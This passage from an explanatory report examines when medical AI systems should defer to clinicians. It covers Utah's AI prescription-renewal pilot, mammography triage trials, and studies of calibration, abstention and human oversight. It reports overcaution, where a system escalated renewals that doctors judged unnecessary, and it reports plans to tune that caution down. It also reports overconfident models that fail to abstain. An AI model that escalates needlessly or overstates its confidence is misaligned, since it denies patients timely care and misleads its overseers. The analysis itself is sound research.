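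Reviewing 250 renewals in each of the list's nine drug classes would take 2,250 reviews, but the agreement counts 250 patients across all 192 drugs. Only five of those drugs are anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would request one of these five. In practice, requests cluster on the most common drugs, so phase one could end before a doctor had reviewed any renewals of some others.

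Even if doctors found no serious errors among 250 patients in phase one, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. That may be good enough for hay fever tablets, but if only a handful of the patients take blood thinners, the results cannot establish much about the error rate for those drugs.

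The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. State officials have said only that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety."

Removing review also makes mistakes harder to undo. If a doctor spots a wrong renewal the next day, the patient has taken only one or two unnecessary tablets. When reviews are monthly, the patient may have finished a 30-day supply before anybody checks the renewal, and at least 90% of renewals will never be checked.

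Utah has since reused the method with quicker checks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose system issues first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. From then on, a doctor checks a sample every week.

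### The first results, per 100 requests

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Applied to 100 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First doctor agreed | about 66 |
| Only a second doctor agreed | about 4 |
| Neither doctor agreed | about 2 |
| **System escalated to a doctor** | **28** |
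| Doctor found the escalation appropriate | about 19 |
| Doctor found it overly cautious | about 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors who disagreed wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

If the system had been working alone, it would have sent all 72 renewals to the pharmacy, including two to six that a doctor would have wanted to know more about. But phase three would also cut doctors' work to about a third of the original, because they would see only the 28 escalated requests and a sample of four to seven renewals.

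These figures call for some caution because Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving a count. The pilot was still in phase one, so the results presumably come from no more than 250 patients, some of whom made several requests. If there were 200 requests, for example, the 91% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

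The 97% agreement rate is also biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the 66 agreed renewals to a second doctor.

A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient's kidneys were failing and neither the patient nor Surescripts reported it, the system and the doctor would probably both approve the renewal, and the results would count this as agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the system interprets a patient's file well, but it doesn't show whether the file is complete.

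Evidence about actual harm is thinner. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

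### The medical board's demand for suspension

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, arguing that a refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

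The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals, and that the board's role is advisory.

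This reply is convincing for phase one, but the board was also worried about the period after it, when the system would renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The American College of Physicians (2026) shared this concern and wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The office gave a fuller answer in its May memorandum, which considers whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's health record. A Surescripts entry shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. A full record may also contain kidney function, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a note that a hospital stopped the drug. The office concedes that this history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

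Its main counterargument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering doctor may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies routinely renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. The board compares the system with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while the office compares it with one working through a queue. Which comparison is fairer depends on how carefully Utah doctors review refills, and the office acknowledges that precise national data on this are limited.

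The office decided against requiring records because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline both why.

The same memorandum weakens that argument. The office proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test. All four drugs were on a list that supposedly excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

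For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office would also have the system ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and planned procedures. Any yes would send the request to a doctor. The patient would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at around day 90 and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones. The state's slides show that it has since removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

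These changes fit the deferral rule better than a single standard for all 192 drugs, because doctors often cannot undo the damage from a brain haemorrhage. Stopping a blood thinner can be just as dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. A system that is unsure about apixaban should therefore get a doctor quickly, with an emergency supply for the patient if that is safe, rather than simply refuse the request.

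### Tuning the system to escalate less

Doctors considered nine of the 28 escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but says that reducing it safely would improve access in the long term, according to the data sheet that TechTarget quotes.

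Loosening the threshold will probably release some of the 19 requests that needed a doctor as well as some of the nine that didn't, because the system could not tell them apart. Suppose the looser threshold releases eight requests, six that were needlessly escalated and two that a doctor should have seen. The change is worthwhile only if missing a necessary escalation does less than three times as much harm as making an unnecessary one. That might be true of hay fever tablets, but not of a blood thinner, where an unnecessary escalation means a video call and a missed necessary one could mean a fatal bleed.

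The possible gain is also modest. Phase three would already cut the doctors' work from 100 requests to between 32 and 35, and perfect tuning would remove only nine more. Patients making those nine requests would get their medicine sooner, but the benefit would usually be small if a doctor is available by video.

Phase three could also bias the tuning. Out of 1,000 requests, doctors would see all 280 escalations and, at the current rate, call about 87 of them overly cautious. Neither doctor would have approved about 22 of the 720 renewals, but a 5–10% sample would catch only one or two of those. A company that weighted all complaints equally would receive far more about excessive caution than about missed problems, and might keep loosening the threshold. It could correct for this by counting each problem in the sample 10 to 20 times, depending on the sample size.

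Doctronic also employs the doctors who decide which escalations were unnecessary, and it would benefit from fewer escalations. That is a good reason for someone else to check the doctors' judgements before the company changes the threshold, even though those judgements may be correct.

Once the company changes the threshold, the earlier results come from a system no longer in use. The same problem arises when it adds drugs, and Pavelle hopes to include injectables for diabetes later. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary on the pilot, TechTarget reports. Vendors may be able to change a system significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Under the agreement, the office's director can approve changes to the plan in writing, and nothing automatically returns the system to phase one.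 A sensible rule would restart prior review for any drugs a change affects.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

The move to phase two has been slower than the company hoped. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after its launch. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the pilot by then, or the state had continued prior review longer than the agreement requires.

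On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running under its agreement, but did not say which phase it was in. The original 12 months ended in October, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

The state has commissioned a third party to validate the data Doctronic reported, but the latest accounts of the pilot include no findings from that review. The office has also set up a joint working group with the medical board. This fills a gap, since ABC News reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

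Utah has approved more pilots, including a second one for prescription refills. That pilot, by August AI, had not begun by early October. In November the same office published a draft law under which neither checking a sample nor checking after the fact would count as meaningful review. Phases two and three would not meet that standard, so a system could work this way only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

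## Breast cancer screening: an AI score decides how many radiologists look

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, doctors would not see most of the renewals. Swedish researchers have tested a more cautious arrangement in breast cancer screening. A radiologist still reads every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and an AI score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too.

Screening is a simple case for the deferral rule because waiting a day or two for a second reading hardly affects a woman's prospects. D is close to zero, so the main burden of review is c, the radiologists' time. Missing a cancer can do large and permanent harm.

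### One reader or two

Swedish screening normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Nearly all of these mammograms are of healthy breasts, since only seven or eight women in 1,000 have a cancer found at screening or in the following two years.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared double reading with using a second reader only for some examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for examinations that scored 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas.

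Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

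| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, as reported in an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

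The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so they could conclude that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. This is the most important result for deferral, because one radiologist instead of two read the scans of most women in the AI group.

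False alarms did not increase noticeably either, with about 15 per 1,000 women without cancer in both groups. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group for further tests and 2.0% of the other group, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The same interim analysis found a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That means about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

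The score can save this much work because it concentrates the cancers in a small group. In a separate cohort, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied in the trial, about one in 19 women with the top score would have cancer, compared with about one in 520 of the others. A second reading in the top group would then be about 27 times as likely to involve a cancer as one in the rest.

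The extra cancers detected in the AI group were presumably found because the scores and marks drew the radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. Dropping second readings cannot explain the increase, since every woman in the other group had two readers. MASAI tested the triage and the marks together, so a hospital that adopted only the triage could not count on the same results.

It is also unclear how much the extra detections help. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have harmed the woman, so detecting them would be overdiagnosis. All of them raise measured sensitivity. The expert panel considers overdiagnosis less likely because most of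 the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But slow-growing cancers can also be like this, so longer follow-up would be more convincing.

In another arrangement, the AI system replaces the second reader instead of deciding who gets one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using Google's software and 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. Human readings before arbitration (the step that settles disagreements) fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, so total reading time fell by only 32%.

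### Why a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm

After a false alarm, a woman returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms. The follow-up tests usually correct the mistake, but they cannot undo the anxiety or the biopsy.

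A missed cancer can grow until it causes symptoms or until the next mammogram. The next invitation usually comes after 1.5 to 2 years in Sweden, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and after three years in the UK. In MASAI, roughly half of the interval cancers were stage T2 or beyond when doctors found them, which usually means a tumour more than 2 cm across. Treatment may still cure such a cancer, or it may come too late.

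Simply counting errors would therefore be misleading. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported screening made about 16 errors, of which 15 were false alarms and between one and two were missed cancers. Cancelling screening would miss about eight cancers but cause no false alarms, halving the number of errors. Screening does better only if a missed cancer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. A system that learns when to defer also needs its errors weighted by harm, or it will learn to avoid common errors at the expense of more harmful ones.

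Overdiagnosis complicates the comparison. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused symptoms, the operation is irreversible and nobody can tell that it was unnecessary. Lowering the recall threshold is therefore not always the safe choice.

### Learning when to defer

MASAI's designers chose in advance which score would trigger a second reading. A system can also learn from past cases when to defer. Researchers call this learning to defer, and it requires a record of the AI system's answer, the clinician's answer and the truth for each case. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

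**(1 − d) × A + d × (H + c)**

Here d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides alone. A is 1 if the AI system is wrong, H is 1 if the clinician is wrong, and c is the penalty for asking. For a group of similar cases, deferring lowers the average when pA − pH > c. This is the deferral rule with the harm of an error set to 1 and the harm of delay included in c.

Chow's reject option, by contrast, depends only on the machine's chance of error, not the radiologists'. Suppose asking a radiologist is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than one percentage point. If the AI system is wrong in 10% of one kind of case and radiologists are wrong in 12%, the system should decide those cases itself. If it is wrong in 4% of another kind and radiologists in 1%, it should defer, even though it is right 96% of the time.

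In an early medical version, *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) added "defer" to the list of antibiotics that an algorithm could choose. The reward for deferring was the reward for whatever the doctor had prescribed, plus a small bonus. A larger bonus made the algorithm defer more often and act only where doctors tended to choose badly.

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applied the idea to medical images in 2023. It works alongside an existing AI system without changing it. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), CoDoC needs only the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case. It does not use the images themselves.

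*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes how CoDoC works. The designer first chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity. For each possible score, CoDoC then estimates whether clinicians or the AI system would do better by that standard, and defers to clinicians where they would. It typically accepts the AI system's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers in between. Cancers are rare even in large datasets (the training set had 243 among 12,169 cases), so CoDoC smooths its estimates to avoid fitting its thresholds to a few unusual patients.

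The researchers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading, it found about as many cancers and reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Google reports 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the preprint (96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC) imply a reduction of about a fifth. Saving that much work would have left about two thirds of the women with no human reader, whereas every woman in MASAI had at least one.

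CoDoC's results also show when deferring is pointless. On chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC learn from the test cases, which would normally invalidate the test, it barely improved those two. For both, pH was hardly ever lower than pA in any range of scores.

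### What happens after the system defers

CoDoC's results come from simulations with historical data. The simulations assume that clinicians will perform on deferred cases as they did before the AI system existed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI system gave its prediction for some causes, and for others the screen showed that the model "defers to you".

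On the conditions that the AI system tended to get wrong, clinicians working without it failed to treat 31% of those that needed treatment. When the system deferred, they failed to treat 42%, while unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. Overall accuracy was higher when the system deferred (55%) than when it showed wrong predictions (50%), but clinicians without any AI reached 62%.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Missed treatment rose by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only two points among those who had, although this comparison was exploratory. The experiment used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so a real system would choose less well.

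The deferral rule should therefore take pH from clinicians who know that the system has deferred. Using the older figure in this experiment would have underestimated missed treatments by about a quarter. MASAI avoids this problem because it measured what radiologists did when they could see the scores, so its results include any automation bias.

An AI system can also give advice when it defers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let a system decide alone, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist its prediction. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Ordinary learning to defer, which lacks the third option, was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone and no better than radiologists. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5% and the system deferred 38% of cases.

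These figures need some caution because the researchers combined the opinions of several radiologists into one and tried many versions of their model. The best version did just as well when it was given only the condition in question and no information about the particular image. On this small dataset, a fixed rule such as "always ask a radiologist about fractures" might have worked equally well.

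### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

CoDoC can work with a badly calibrated AI system because it learns from past outcomes how reliable each score is. Many simpler designs apply a threshold to the system's stated confidence, and they fail if that confidence is wrong.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and give a probability for each option, on 1,273 questions from American medical exams. For answers to which it gave at least 90% probability, one model, JEV, had an average confidence of 98.2% and was right 98.3% of the time. Another model, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 97.9% on such answers but was right only 89.2% of the time. Across all 13 models, the error rate on such answers ranged from 1.7%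 to 12.8%.

Suppose a hospital uses two such systems for a decision where an error does 10 points of irreversible harm. Review by a doctor would lower the error rate to 1%, and its burden is 0.3 points per case. Review is then worthwhile if the system has more than a 4% chance of being wrong, so the hospital tells both systems to defer when their confidence is below 96%. Over 1,000 cases where each system states 98%, the results would be:

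| | Calibrated system | Overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of error | 2% | 2% |
| Actual chance of error | 2% | 11% |
| Harm if the system acts alone | 200 points | 1,100 points |
| Harm and burden with review | 400 points | 400 points |
| What the threshold makes it do | act | act |
| What it should do | act | defer |

The overconfident system causes 700 points of avoidable harm while following its instructions exactly. Raising the threshold to 99% would fix this, but it would also send the calibrated system's cases to a doctor for no benefit. A better solution is to check each system against cases with known outcomes and treat the overconfident system's 98% as 89%.

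Even a calibrated model can lead to different decisions on the same case when its score is near the threshold. Freyer and colleagues asked every question three times, and JEV returned identical probabilities for only 45% of them. The changes were small on average, but a case that scored 91% on one run and 89% on the next would be escalated only the second time.

### Whether language models abstain when they should

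A model can also decline to answer, or abstain. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five language models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 82.8% of its answers correct and an average stated confidence of 80.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got half the questions right, but its stated confidence was 99%.

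The researchers then replaced each correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best of the five models, chose it 38% of the time. The test is somewhat unfair, because the questions still contained all the clinical details and "none of the above" would have been more accurate. But a model that picks a wrong treatment because the right one isn't listed would also be dangerous in a hospital.

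GPT-5's stated confidence was more useful than whether it abstained. It answered 81% of the altered questions wrongly, but it was both wrong and more than 80% confident on only 19% of them. A hospital that sent every answer below that confidence level to a doctor would have caught about three quarters of the errors. It would also have sent doctors many correct answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was only about 81%.

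In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed important clinical details from exam questions and had people judge whether a model ought to abstain. The models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the judges thought they should. When the models did abstain, the judges agreed 71% of the time. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or asking for step-by-step reasoning. A designer should therefore include "defer" among the possible answers instead of relying on a model to defer without that option.

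Newer models can be more cautious when they act as agents in a patient's record. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right in 93% of tasks where it should do nothing and in 77% of those that required an action. This is encouraging, but a model that can tell when a patient needs no treatment may still fail to recognise when someone else should decide.

Calibration also varies widely outside medicine. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human tester did better than all the models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that makes models' stated confidence more accurate when they answer questions about medical images. The trained model made fewer wrong recommendations by abstaining when its confidence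 fell below a threshold.

### When patients or scanners differ from the training data

A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds with data from 2016, but the new mammograms were from 2023. After about two weeks, the software was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

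The software still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, but a given score no longer indicated the same level of risk. Equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

In a scheme like MASAI's, a general rise in scores would waste time but do little harm by sending more women to a second reader, while a general fall would leave more cancers with a single reader. Updating the software can also change who gets a second reader. A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it gave that score to no more of the interval cancers than the older version did.

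Dvijotham and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they applied a mammography system developed on other data to a new American population. The system was less accurate there, so they retrained CoDoC, the deferral step, on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The combination could then match the radiologists' sensitivity with fewer false alarms and less than half the readings. A hospital can therefore adapt the deferral step without rebuilding the AI system if it has enough local cases with known outcomes.

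Those outcomes take longer to emerge than a change in the recall rate, which a hospital can notice within weeks, as the London sites did. If the software began to give low scores to one kind of tumour, the recall rate would hardly change, because screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. The missed tumours would appear over the next two or three years.

Sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist would provide earlier evidence, but the sample would have to be large. If a programme screened 50,000 women and rechecked 5% of the low scores, the sample would be 2,200 mammograms. At the earlier estimate of one cancer in 520, it would include about four cancers, some of which the first radiologist would already have found.

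## Doctors supervising an AI system that makes mistakes

A doctor who checks an AI system's work is useful only if she catches mistakes the system made. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Doctors in Utah agreed with most of the renewals they reviewed, but agreement doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake. To measure that, researchers need a system whose mistakes they already know.

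### A heart-sound system that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised study in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

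Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Researchers have proposed this second arrangement, called cognitive forcing, as a remedy for automation bias because it makes doctors think about the case before they see the machine's answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The system was wrong on all of the last ten and there were only two possible answers, so participants overruled 58% of those wrong answers and accepted 42%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study with similar figures, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

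Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Anyone who fully understood what was happening could have scored 100% on the last ten recordings by reversing all the system's answers.

On the first ten recordings, the system was still working well and got nine right. Participants who used it were right only 81% of the time, so human review nearly doubled the error rate, from 10% to 19%. Participants must have overruled about 10% of the system's correct answers if nobody caught its one error, and about 21% if everyone did.

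### Why forming a view first did not help

On the last ten recordings, participants who had classified the sound before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that cognitive forcing helped.

The cognitive forcing group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. These participants could still interpret the heart sounds, but some changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice. Their confidence in their own answers also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

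That was a sensible reaction at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), believes that the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are six to one that the doctor is wrong. The same doctor should expect to disagree with the system in about two cases in ten. At the reliability the researchers set, disagreements would rise to more than four in ten for the second set of recordings and eight in ten for the last. This increase was a warning sign, but it is easy to miss when each case seems to be a separate problem.

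The study has several limitations. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience did not affect the results. Participants worked in a quiet room on a single task, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. The system also collapsed within 40 cases, always in the same order. The last ten recordings combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't tell which did more damage. Failures in a hospital may be subtler, and hospital doctors are more likely to be tired or interrupted.

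### An AI system that takes the history and leaves the advice to a doctor

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate AI agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is Level I autonomy on the AMA's scale.

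The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 fictional cases. Actors played each case three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 doctors early in their careers, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results. An AI rater scored the diagnoses.

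| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

This review was workable partly because the reviewing doctor could check the note against what the patient had written, and reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. They could also work at their own pace. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a medical chatbot, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. A later review is only possible if the patient can safely wait.

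The reviewers were much less successful at improving the diagnosis. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. The same group of reviewers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' diagnoses in ten. The deferral rule predicts this pattern when the interviewer is more accurate. Some of the difference may be regression to the mean, since unusually good diagnoses had more room to get worse.

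Independent raters found no statistically significant difference in quality between the edited and unedited notes, so the study does not show that the reviewers did harm overall. The edits often added safety warnings or more urgent referrals, and the ratings may have missed the value of these. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software did not allow. The early-career doctors were also at a disadvantage because they are used to discussing a diagnosis during the interview. All the cases were fictional, and Google funded the study.

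### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science comparing a system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI models receive all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO has to choose which questions, examinations and tests are needed, and it revises its hypotheses as results come in.

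In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the paper in which a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and never reached the right diagnosis. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and ordered the vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

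EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from The New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

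The system did not get these results simply by ordering more tests. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), MAI-DxO reached 79.9% diagnostic accuracy at an estimated $2,397 per case, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reached 20% at $2,963.

Simulated cases are good evidence that a system can choose useful questions and interpret the answers. But the answers in a simulation are already on file, whereas a real patient may be confused, forget a symptom or refuse a test. The journal's cases are also puzzles with a known solution, and a system that recognises scurvy well might order too many tests for people who are just tired. The emergency cases partly address this worry. Neither set of cases measured the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists they would normally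 consult. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date.

The main gap in Microsoft's evidence about deferral is that it compared the system with doctors working without it, not with doctors reviewing its answers. On the very hard cases, the system is wrong 17% of the time. Suppose a reviewing doctor corrects 36% of those errors, which is generous because the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for doctors too. Review then lowers the error rate only if the doctor overrules fewer than about 7% of the system's correct diagnoses. For the emergency cases, if the doctor corrects 47% of the errors, the limit is about 12%.

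Doctors may well exceed those limits. Participants in the heart-sound study overruled 10% to 21% of the correct answers from a system that was working well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and may accept wrong ones that match what they already thought. This is confirmation bias, which a doctor can have as well as automation bias.

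### Why a poor reviewer can still prevent harm

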